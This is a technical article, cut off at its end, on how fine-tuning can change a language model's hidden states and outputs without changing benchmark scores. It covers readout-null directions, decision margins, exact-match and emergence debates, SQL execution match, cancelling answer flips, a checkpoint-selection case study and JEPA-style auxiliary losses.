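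A loss on hidden states may not determine them uniquely either. In *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an encoder $f$ turns two related observations into vectors, and a predictor $p$ computes the second vector from the first. If the prediction is perfect, then for any invertible matrix $A$, the encoder $Af(x)$ with the predictor $A\,p(A^{-1}z)$ is perfect too. So very different hidden states can minimize a loss of this kind, although with imperfect predictions only rotations and reflections keep the squared error exactly the same.

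Two networks can produce the same outputs even when neither is a transformed copy of the other. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network of four noisy on-off units with a feed-forward chain. In the recurrent network, the input influences the output through all the other units, while in the chain it travels along a single path. Yet two time steps after the input, the output unit has the same probability of being on in both networks. Setting the input and observing the output at that moment therefore gives no evidence about which network it is, however many trials are run. Also recording one interior unit, with a sensor that errs 10% of the time, gives expected odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

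He and colleagues built this pair deliberately, but they also found milder cases among ordinary trained networks. Two training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed scored 99% and 97% on the same task. In one run a single attention head was enough to carry the answer, and in the other it took five.

### An example with three tokens

The other mechanisms are easier to see in a model with only three tokens, A, B and C, and three-dimensional hidden states. The tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (−1, −1, 0), and for now the model has no final normalisation. For the hidden state (2, 1, 0), the logits are 2, 1 and −3, so A is the most likely token, with a probability of 0.73.

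Suppose fine-tuning moves this state to (2, 1, 10). The drift is 0.78, which is large for a single state, but the logits don't change because all three token vectors have a zero in the third place. If the state moves to (1.2, 1.1, 0) instead, the drift is only 0.04 and A is still the most likely token, but its probability falls to 0.52. If the state moves slightly further, to (1, 1.1, 0), B becomes the most likely token, even though the drift is 0.07, less than a tenth of the drift that left the logits unchanged.

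Final normalisation alters part of this picture. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Leaving out the learned scaling factors, the winners and their probabilities are:

| Final hidden state | Drift | No normalisation | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0 | A, 0.73 | A, 0.67 | A, 0.72 |
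| (2, 1, 10) | 0.78 | A, 0.73 | A, 0.44 | C, 0.80 |
| (1.2, 1.1, 0) | 0.04 | A, 0.52 | A, 0.52 | A, 0.51 |
| (1, 1.1, 0) | 0.07 | B, 0.51 | B, 0.52 | B, 0.52 |

Under RMSNorm, the 10 in the third place makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks the other two entries. All logits move towards zero by the same factor, which preserves their order. A greedy decoder therefore still picks A, but the model gives A a much lower probability.

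Under LayerNorm, the third entry does affect the logits. The average of (2, 1, 10) is 4.33, and subtracting it from each entry lowers the logits of A and B by 4.33 and raises that of C by 8.67. LayerNorm instead removes the direction (1, 1, 1). The state (7, 6, 5) differs from (2, 1, 0) by 5 in every entry, so it gives exactly the same probabilities despite a drift of 0.15. The unembedding matrix alone therefore doesn't determine which directions the readout ignores.

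### Directions that the readout ignores or barely weighs

Real unembedding matrices have many more rows than columns, so they may not map any direction exactly to zero, but they map some close to it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th of 768. Changing a hidden state along one of the dozen or so directions with near-zero singular values therefore has hardly any direct effect on the logits.

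The model nevertheless uses these directions. In the last feed-forward network, Stolfo and colleagues found six "entropy neurons" with unusually large output weights that point almost entirely into this near-empty space. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average value, once with the final normalisation responding as usual and once with its scale held constant. Holding the scale constant made the effect on the loss much smaller for entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Entropy neurons act mainly by lengthening the hidden state, as the 10 did in the RMSNorm column, so they change the model's confidence but rarely its choice of token. The researchers found similar neurons in models as large as LLaMA2 7B. If fine-tuning altered only these neurons, greedy answers would mostly stay the same, but the log-likelihood of the reference could change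 noticeably.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) cites earlier work that found a substantial part of a hidden state's norm, or length, in these directions. A change along them can therefore produce a large drift in the hidden state with little direct effect on the next token.

Directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least have little effect on the logits when averaged over the whole vocabulary, but they can still have a large effect on the predicted probabilities. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each text, Xu took the 5% of directions that the matrix amplifies least and replaced the final hidden state's component in them with that component's average over other texts. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length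 in random directions. The changes in the least amplified directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and raised the loss several times as much.

The explanation is that next-token prediction depends mostly on differences between a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a model may hesitate between "cup" and "glass". Raising both logits by 5 doesn't affect the choice between them, but a small change in their difference may reverse it. The total movement of the logits counts every pair of tokens equally, and nearly all pairs consist of tokens that have no chance of appearing. For small changes, the effect on the probabilities is instead

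$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p') \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v<w} p_v\,p_w\,(\delta z_v - \delta z_w)^2$$

where $\delta z_v$ is the change in token $v$'s logit. The weights $p_vp_w$ are negligible unless both tokens are plausible.

The three-token model has the same property. Its unembedding matrix scales the direction (1, 1, 0) by $\sqrt3$ and the direction (1, −1, 0) by 1. From (1.2, 1.1, 0), a step of length 0.1 along (1, 1, 0) moves the logit vector by 0.17 but doesn't change A's lead over B. A step of the same length along (−1, 1, 0) moves the logit vector by only 0.1 but makes B the top token.

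The effect Xu reports varies across texts. The total change in probabilities exceeded that of random changes in only 47% to 68% of the texts, depending on the model. Most of the excess loss came from the tenth of texts where it was largest. In these texts, the two leading candidate tokens tended to differ mainly along the least amplified directions. A benchmark could easily contain few such cases. Xu cites earlier studies in which removing these directions from the final layer barely changed top-token rankings and task accuracy. But when Xu tested one of those methods on Llama-3.1-8B, the removal changed the top token more often than random removals of equal length did.

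Xu's results are compatible with the work on entropy neurons. Xu held the normalisation scale fixed to isolate the direct effect on the logits, whereas entropy neurons act mainly through that scale. The same group of directions can have both effects.

### Decision regions

Greedy decoding discards still more. A token $a$ wins if its logit is at least as large as every other logit, so its decision region consists of all normalised final hidden states $u$ with

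$$(w_a - w_v)\cdot u \ge 0 \quad \text{for every token } v$$

where $w_v$ is token $v$'s row of the unembedding matrix. Each of these conditions cuts the space in two along a flat boundary. The region therefore has flat sides and no dents, and any point on a straight line between two of its points also belongs to it.

The margin $m$ is the gap between the two highest logits. The shortest move that brings the runner-up $b$ level with $a$ has length

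$$\frac{m}{\lVert w_a - w_b\rVert}$$

In the three-token model without normalisation, the distance to the nearest boundary is 0.71 at (2, 1, 0) and 0.07 at (1.2, 1.1, 0). The move to (2, 1, 10) had a length of 10 but was parallel to every boundary, so it brought the state no closer to any of them. Whether a move changes the token depends less on its length than on whether it is towards a boundary and how near that boundary was at the start.

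Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, measured the margin between the two highest logits at 256,577 positions in Wikipedia text, using the base version of Qwen3.5-4B. The median margin was 1.03, which makes the leading token about 2.8 times as probable as the runner-up. At 5% of positions the margin was below 0.065, which is almost a tie. At that rate, a 40-token answer would contain two near-ties on average, and a small change in the hidden state could flip either one. Computing the logits in the usual 16-bit format erased small differences between margins, leaving only 223 distinct values across all the positions.

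Brett then trained the model for 200 steps with an added loss that pushes the leading candidates apart. The median margin rose by 28%, to 1.32, and average accuracy on six benchmarks didn't fall. Some predictions also crossed into other decision regions. On the text used for this training, the model newly predicted about 16,300 tokens correctly and lost about 5,300 that it had previously got right. The experiment covers one model and one seed. It has no control run without the added loss, so ordinary training on the same text may explain part of the gain.

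### Does the place within a region affect later text?

In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, Huang and colleagues use these regions, which they call Voronoi cells, to argue for adding a second loss. (Strictly, a Voronoi cell contains the points nearest to a given centre, which matches a decision region only if all token vectors have the same length. According to Brett, the lengths are nearly equal in Qwen3.5-4B.) Next-token training does not determine where in the cell a hidden state lies. They argue that two texts with similar beginnings may pass through the same token's cell at different places, which lead to different next hidden states and so to different continuations. If training puts a state in the wrong place within the right cell, the model may continue with the wrong text. In their example, two sentences share the token "researcher", and a misplaced state leads the model to credit an arbitrary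 person with Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a hidden state's place in its cell affects the next hidden state. In a standard transformer, the last-layer state at one position is not an input to the next position. *Semantic Tube Prediction* itself defines each hidden state as a function of the tokens so far, $h_t = f(x_{\le t})$.

Wang and colleagues spell out what a new position can use. According to Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, layer $\ell$ at position $t$ has access to the following earlier states:

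$$\{(t',\ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

Attention in each layer draws only on the output of lower layers, so only the readout uses the last layer's output. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two routes for information from earlier positions. Attention carries it to higher layers, and the chosen token carries it back to the bottom layer. The paper also estimates the capacity of the second route. With a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while a last-layer state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits.

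Adding a vector to the last-layer state at one position leaves a greedily decoded text unchanged if the vector is small enough that the same token still scores highest. The program appends the same token and all lower-layer states stay the same, so the rest of the text is identical. Adding the vector one layer lower may change later text even if the token at that position stays the same, because attention in the last layer uses the altered state at every later position.

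Last-layer states that share a most likely token but differ in other ways often precede different continuations, because both the last-layer states and the continuations depend on the lower-layer states. Later positions get the difference from the lower layers, not from the last-layer state itself. Under random sampling, differences between these last-layer states also matter directly, because they change the token probabilities. A loss on the last layer may still help, since training with it adjusts the weights of all layers, and Huang and colleagues report higher accuracy with theirs. But to find out whether fine-tuning could alter later text, a researcher should measure the change in the lower layers, because drift computed only at the last layer is a poor guide.

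Directions that barely affect the readout can still be important in lower layers. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) introduced the name "dark" for the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the unembedding matrix. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave models a string of 64 random tokens followed by the same string, which a language model can normally copy almost perfectly. They then swapped the dark components of the hidden states between different strings, in four consecutive layers at a time in the middle of the network. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero for many groups of layers. Copying stayed largely intact when they instead swapped other directions, chosen to do equal damage to the prediction of ordinary text.

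Another test used passages containing a planted fact that contradicts common knowledge, this time shuffling the dark components among positions within each text. Without shuffling, Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases on the NQ-Swap benchmark. Shuffling in layers 20 to 23 reduced this to 22%, compared with 81% for the matched control. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about cities, which the model answers from memory, fell only from 100% to 99%. The effect was milder in Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 83% to 65% on NQ-Swap. For most groups of layers, the dark exchange had little effect on the loss on ordinary text. Testing only that loss or the recall of facts would therefore have missed most of the damage.

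Some new designs feed information from the last layer back into the model. Wang and colleagues combine the last-layer state with the embedding of the chosen token, and their billion-parameter models perform about as well as standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. Tirosh and colleagues feed back the probabilities of the top 1,024 tokens. In such models, where the last-layer state lies within a decision region can directly affect the next position, so the argument about Voronoi cells is much stronger.

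### The small subspace that a benchmark uses

Even a change that affects the output may not affect a given benchmark score. A test of medical knowledge uses only some of a model's abilities, and the hidden states may encode the relevant distinctions in a small number of directions. If a score depends on $k$ directions out of $d$, then on average $k/d$ of the squared length of a random change lies in those directions. For $k = 10$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 0.24% of the squared length, or about 5% of the length. Fine-tuning doesn't change hidden states at random, and training for a task may well concentrate the change in the directions that task depends on, but a benchmark on another subject could still miss most of it.

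Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, looked for such directions in 50 models from six families, which developers had fine-tuned in various ways. For each model and benchmark, they found the low-dimensional subspace of the frozen hidden states that best separates correct from incorrect answers with a linear rule. The benchmarks were MMLU (many school and university subjects), MedQA (medical questions) and AGIEval (questions drawn from human exams). They then compared the subspaces with a similarity measure that doesn't depend on the models' coordinates.

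Within one benchmark, the subspaces that separate right from wrong answers were strongly aligned across unrelated models, with similarities of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly orthogonal, though those for benchmarks with similar demands overlapped somewhat. A change confined to the MedQA subspace would therefore hardly affect the AGIEval subspace. It could raise the MedQA score and leave the AGIEval score flat even if both metrics worked correctly.

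This conclusion needs some caution because the linear rules for every model target the same correct answers to the same questions, so some agreement within a benchmark is unsurprising, and random subspaces are a weak baseline. A linear rule also finds directions that predict whether an answer is correct, but the model may not use those directions when it answers. Kim and Lee found that the rules were at least as accurate as the models' generated answers, which suggests that the readout doesn't always use information in the hidden states.

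The directions that a score depends on may also have little to do with the subject of the test. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) searched Qwen3-8B for the directions behind its judgements of logical arguments, which the model had to give as 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. In the last layer examined, the model used the subspace to choose between the symbols 1 and 2. Intervening on it reduced accuracy on MMLU questions to 0% when the answer options were 1 and 2, but the model did not use the same subspace to output the options A and B. Fine-tuning could therefore ruin a benchmark score by altering those directions without affecting the model's logic, or could improve its logic in other directions without raising the score.

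## What the scoring rule and the average discard

Fine-tuning can change a model's hidden states enough to alter some of its output tokens without changing the benchmark score, because the scoring rule and the averaging over items both discard information.

### Twenty tokens that must all be right

Exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, which makes it an uneven measure of progress. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected score is then $p^L$. For 20 tokens:

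| $p$ | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match, $p^{20}$ | Expected matches in 2,500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 0.00004 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 | 304 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 | 896 |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1,669 |

A model whose per-token accuracy $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 makes two fewer mistakes per 20-token answer, but on a test of 2,500 items it would most likely score zero both times. Raising $p$ from 0.95 to 0.98 removes only 0.6 mistakes per answer but adds 31 percentage points to the score. The slope of the exact-match curve is $20p^{19}$, so a small change in $p$ moves the score by a smaller amount until $p$ reaches about 0.85, where the score is only 4%, and by a larger amount after that. For longer answers, the steep part of the curve is closer to $p = 1$. With 100 tokens, $p = 0.98$ gives a score of 13%.

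The formula is a simplification because it treats all token probabilities as equal. Under random sampling, the probability of producing the reference is exactly the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the earlier tokens being right. In a regular expression, a closing bracket may be almost certain, while the correctness of the answer depends on one or two other tokens. If 18 tokens have a probability of 1 and two have a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.95, but exact match is 0.25 instead of 0.36. Differences between items raise exact match instead. If every token has $p = 1$ on half the items and $p = 0.9$ on the other half, the average is again 0.95, but exact match is 0.56.

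Changes in probability are uneven too. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. Overall, the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the share of probability that moved between tokens. On GSM8K math problems, however, a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence between the original's probabilities and the copy's. For the same average KL divergence, a standard measure of this difference, fewer top tokens changed than on ordinary text.

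### The debate over emergent abilities

The effect of $p^L$ became well known through a dispute about larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of metric could produce this pattern. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, $p$ rises smoothly, but exact match on a long answer stays near zero before it climbs steeply. They acknowledged in a footnote that token errors aren't independent.

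"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. The same outputs improved gradually when scored by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to obtain the reference answer. With more test items, even the small models had above-chance accuracy. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact string match or multiple-choice accuracy.

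Exact match can hide gradual improvement, but some improvements are sudden under continuous metrics as well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training. The probability of the correct option began to rise only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar jumps in Pythia models on single prompts, such as one that asks the model to continue a repeated string. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one reproduced most of the jump. In these cases the metric reflected a sudden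 change inside the model.

Whether a model acquires an ability can also depend on its random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the last attention layer and output head of each to random values, and continued training them on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. One group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other group scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The copies also fell into two groups when measured by a continuous loss.

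For tasks scored by exact match, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous counterpart, the loss on the worst token of each reference answer:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\max_i\big(-\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

The worst token's loss suits exact match because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If that loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, every token of the reference has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding must reproduce the reference. A fine-tuned model that still scores 0% on exact match may therefore show progress on this measure.

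The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. A sudden rise in exact match during fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether the underlying change was sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score where possible and separating items by difficulty, because averaging over easy and hard items can itself produce an apparent threshold.

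Continuous scores, however, differ in what information they keep. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how multiple-choice scores are computed, from the log-likelihood of the correct option to accuracy. For each question, they measured how closely each score correlated with the computing power used for training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions with the log-likelihood, but for only about 40% after they divided the correct option's probability by the total for all options. The Brier score, the squared error of the option probabilities, is also continuous but did no better than this normalized probability, and accuracy did worse.

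The later steps also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If fine-tuning raises the correct option's probability from 0.20 to 0.30 and a wrong option's from 0.10 to 0.35, the log-likelihood of the correct answer improves, but the model now chooses the wrong one.

### Equivalent answers written differently

Exact match penalises equivalent answers in SQL, the language of database queries, just as it does in regular expressions such as `(a|b)` and `(b|a)`. For example, `age > 30 AND city = 'Oslo'` selects the same rows as `city = 'Oslo' AND age > 30`, but *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out that a difference in the order of conditions is enough to give an exact-match score of 0. *OptiSQL* (2026) reduces this problem by standardising keyword capitalisation, spacing and the order of simple `AND` conditions before it compares queries. The benchmark Spider also ignores order,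 according to *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026), by splitting each query into clauses and comparing their parts as unordered sets. But these methods won't match `age > 30` with `NOT age <= 30`.

Functional match can be exact for regular expressions. A computer can convert each expression into a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads text one character at a time, and check whether the two machines accept the same strings. Locascio and colleagues used this kind of test, as did Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) in *InfeRE*. For SQL, no general procedure can decide whether two queries are equivalent, so evaluators usually use execution match on a single test database.

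Two different queries can return the same rows by chance. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a query that passed without a necessary `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes duplicates, because the test database contained none. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) notes that when a database holds little data, many wrong queries return the same empty result. Execution match can also reject a useful query, for example one that lists the right columns in a different order.

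*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common lucky matches are. Its program searches for a small database on which the generated query and the reference query return different results. When the program was used to check ten systems on BIRD, a widely used benchmark, their accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2% and their ranking changed.

The lower figures can understate accuracy, because the reference was often the query at fault. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, and the database treats the lone string `'+-'` as false, so patients with that value wrongly count as abnormal. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this reference in meaning. On the official database, the reference and a correct query happen to return the same date of birth, so execution match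 accepts the correct query, but the stricter check rejects it.

Functional match therefore removes exact match's penalty for harmless differences in wording. It is still all-or-nothing, though, and it still depends on the reference being correct. It can also miss changes that exact match picks up. If fine-tuning teaches a model to put its query conditions in the same order as the references, exact match rises and functional match stays the same. That is the right outcome if only the query's result matters, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model's output changed at all would learn more from comparing the strings.

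Text around the answer causes further errors. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained further on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, which made the answer hard for the scoring program to find. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Without them, a lapse in following instructions would have looked like a loss of knowledge. Such a formatting failure could just as easily hide a gain in knowledge.

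### Gains and losses that cancel

A flip is an item that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) gives a simple formula for the effect of flips on the average. If $V$ of $N$ items flip and a fraction $f$ of those flips are gains, then

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

When half the flips are gains, the score doesn't change, however many flips there are.

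Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this happens routinely when developers compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits. Across six compression schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Also counting cases where one wrong answer replaced another would have raised the figure for MMLU by 43%.

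Damage to a model can correct many of its wrong answers. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the average margin of Llama2-70b was 0.758 for right answers and 0.434 for wrong ones, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

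On a hypothetical test where a model got 60 answers right and 40 wrong, these rates would mean that three right answers became wrong and about 5.4 wrong answers changed. If a third of those changed answers landed on the correct option, as chance would suggest with four options, the model would gain 1.8 right answers. Its score would fall by only 1.2 points, although almost five answers had switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that more than a third usually land on the correct option, which brings gains and losses closer to balance.

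The same cancellation affects perplexity, which is computed from the average log-probability of the tokens in a text, so higher probabilities for some tokens can offset lower ones for others. But on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, compressed models with many flips gave clearly worse answers than the originals.

Answers also flip when the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models the same 433 questions in two languages, and the flips between languages largely cancelled out in the total scores. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed thousands of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions. This didn't change gpt-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but its chance of answering a given question correctly moved by 4.3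 points on average, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points.

Those figures already exclude ordinary randomness. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang sampled 20 answers per question without the pseudo-words, estimated how much instability would appear if nothing had changed, and subtracted it. Their highest instability was 13.6 points, but the average score in that test also rose by 8.5 points, so it is a weaker example of cancellation than it seems.

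Harmon and colleagues counted gains and losses separately in almost 30 comparisons of models before and after further training. Training base models to reason step by step produced large gains in mathematics and logic, moderate losses in general knowledge, and large losses on questions about culture. An overall average would have let the gains offset the losses, even though knowing more algebra doesn't make up for forgetting a fact.

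Some apparent losses are only lucky guesses that didn't recur. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of items lost in this way, for questions with $k$ options and accuracies $a$ before and $a'$ after training, as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

The correction multiplies the share of items the model guessed correctly before training by its overall error rate afterwards. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right, the correction removes 2 of the 10 points lost. (The paper says about 6 points remain, but its formula leaves 8.) The correction is probably too small, because the questions a model guesses on are harder than average, so it is more likely to miss them after training.

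### Floors, ceilings and contaminated items

Guessing also limits how much loss a benchmark can show. If a model scores 30% on four-option questions, about 23 of those 30 points come from luck under Harmon and colleagues' model of guessing. The model has only about 7 points of knowledge to lose, so a small drop would not be evidence that training is harmless. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang give a similar warning about gpt-4.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Its instability there was only 1.0 points, but this may just be because its accuracy was 3.8%.

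By contrast, a model that scores 98% can gain at most two points, whatever fine-tuning adds, though it could still lose many more. Wrong reference answers lower the ceiling further, since a model that answers those items correctly gets no credit. An improvement on those items can even reduce the score.

A test item is contaminated if the training data contains it or a close copy. If the model had memorised the answer before fine-tuning, it will probably answer correctly both before and after, so the item can't show an improvement. If the item is in the fine-tuning data, the score can rise without the model learning anything it could apply to new questions.

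### One project, four measures

*The Resolution Blind Spot* (Zhang and Fan, November 2026) describes a project in which several of these problems occurred together. The project adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teaching computer science in Chinese, using a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. Seven of the nine fine-tuned checkpoints belonged to a chain in which later rounds built on an earlier one. The other two started from the original model, with more trainable weights and larger batches.

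The team had compared checkpoints by validation loss (next-token loss on held-out text), character F1 (token F1 computed on characters), and an AI judge. Zhang and Fan later added a factual audit of 1,359 multiple-choice questions. None of the questions closely resembled the fine-tuning data, though some may have been in Qwen's original training data.

Validation loss and character F1 disagreed first. During a run of three passes through the data, validation loss was lowest after the first pass, at 1.559, and rose to 1.622 by the third. Character F1 rose throughout, from 0.432 to 0.454. Choosing by loss would have meant stopping after one pass, and choosing by F1 would have meant keeping the last checkpoint. The audit then contradicted the other measures:

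| Checkpoint | Training | Earlier result | Audit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | lowest reported character F1 | 70.86% |
| `weak_focus` | repeated practice on weak topics | highest character F1 | 67.11% |
| `corr` | corrections of earlier mistakes | in use; tied with `verified` | 67.92% |
| `verified` | fresh start with checked data | tied with `corr` | 70.79% |

The checkpoint with the best character F1 had the worst factual accuracy of all ten. It had learned to write more like the reference answers, and at greater length on general questions, and the resemblance raised its F1. The judge's average rating on general questions fell from 3.70 to 3.48, but on the weak topics the judge gave this checkpoint its highest rating.

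The judge also compared `verified` with the model then in use and preferred each of them 61 times, so the team discarded `verified`. In the audit, `verified` correctly answered 124 questions that `corr` got wrong, and `corr` correctly answered 85 that `verified` got wrong, a difference of 2.87 points. Zhang and Fan conclude that the team rejected a model that was better on facts and just as good at explaining. The claim about facts is well supported, but the claim about explaining relies on the tie, and 122 decided comparisons are too few to show that two models explain equally well.

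It is also unclear which model the judge evaluated. Zhang and Fan call `corr` the production model, but their list of comparisons includes one between "prod" and "corr". The chained checkpoints scored between 67.11% and 68.65% in the audit, so `verified` was ahead by at least two points whichever checkpoint the judge evaluated.

The audit's accuracy score also missed some changes. Accuracy differed by only 0.07 points between the original model and `verified`, but 99 answers had flipped, 50 from right to wrong and 49 from wrong to right. The average loss on the correct option also fell from 2.03 to 1.24, partly because the original model had been overconfident. Zhang and Fan call the flips "representational drift", although they recorded only outputs, not hidden states. The accuracy score also compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. The original model gave these letters practically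 all of its probability, while the chained checkpoints gave them only 85% to 91%. A test that required the model to write out a letter might have counted some of that difference as errors.

An earlier comparison shows how an average can hide both a gain and a loss. The team had trained `corr` with 231 examples aimed at 39 validation questions that the previous model had answered badly. The judge preferred `corr` by 22 to 9 on those 39 questions, but the result on all 176 validation questions was 69 to 71. By subtraction, `corr` lost by 47 to 62 on the other 137. Zhang and Fan say that these questions diluted the gain, but the loss on them was large enough to cancel it.

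The gain itself is also uncertain, because some of the 22 wins may come from questions that closely matched `corr`'s training data. The team had generated the corrections from the failed validation questions, and 12 of the 176 questions closely resembled a training example, including three that were identical to one.

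## Fine-tuning objectives that act on hidden states, and what the task scores showed

Several recent methods fine-tune language models with an auxiliary objective on their hidden states. Their experiments are a useful test of task metrics because the researchers deliberately changed something inside the model, then measured its task scores. Scores usually rose, sometimes by more than ten points, though some hardly changed. Much of the improvement came from the model ending its answers in the right place.

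### Predicting one hidden state from another

The methods adapt the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which first succeeded with images. A JEPA takes two views of the same content, such as two parts of a photograph, and turns each into an embedding, a single vector representing the whole view. The network learns to predict one embedding from the other, without having to reproduce the pixels.

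In LLM-JEPA, the views are a description and its regular expression, or a question and its SQL query. Huang and colleagues use the last-layer hidden state of a view's last token as its embedding, and block attention between the views so that neither embedding can draw on the other. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos(\mathrm{Pred}(h_{\text{text}}),\, h_{\text{code}})\big]$$

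The language model itself is the predictor. The program appends $k$ special tokens to the description and takes the hidden state at the last one. With $k = 0$ there is no predictor, and the loss trains the two embeddings to point in the same direction.

Semantic Tube Prediction needs no pairs. Huang and colleagues pick three positions $s < r < t$ in a text and add the loss

$$1 - \cos(h_t - h_r,\; h_r - h_s)$$

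computed on last-layer hidden states. It is 0 if the path through the three states is straight, 1 if it makes a right-angled turn at $r$, and 2 if it doubles back. Their hypothesis is that the hidden states of error-free text follow a nearly straight path over short stretches.

DLLM-JEPA (Nam) works with masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The method masks 20% of the tokens in one copy of a text and 70% in another, then averages the hidden states of each copy. A small added network learns to predict the average for the 70% copy from the average for the 20% copy.

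*BERT-JEPA* (Gillin, Lalani and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentence and its translation as the two views. The model is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, and the embedding is the last-layer hidden state of a special token at the start of every input. The loss pulls the embeddings of a sentence and its translation together and pushes them away from those of the other sentences in the batch.

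All four losses use the last layer, but they also affect earlier layers. Nam found that after faster training on GSM8K, DLLM-JEPA produced 1.64 times as much drift as ordinary fine-tuning in the middle third of the layers, compared with 1.38 times in the early third and 1.18 times in the late third. The relative increase in drift was therefore largest well below the layer where Nam computed the loss.

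### Why a token-prediction loss stays

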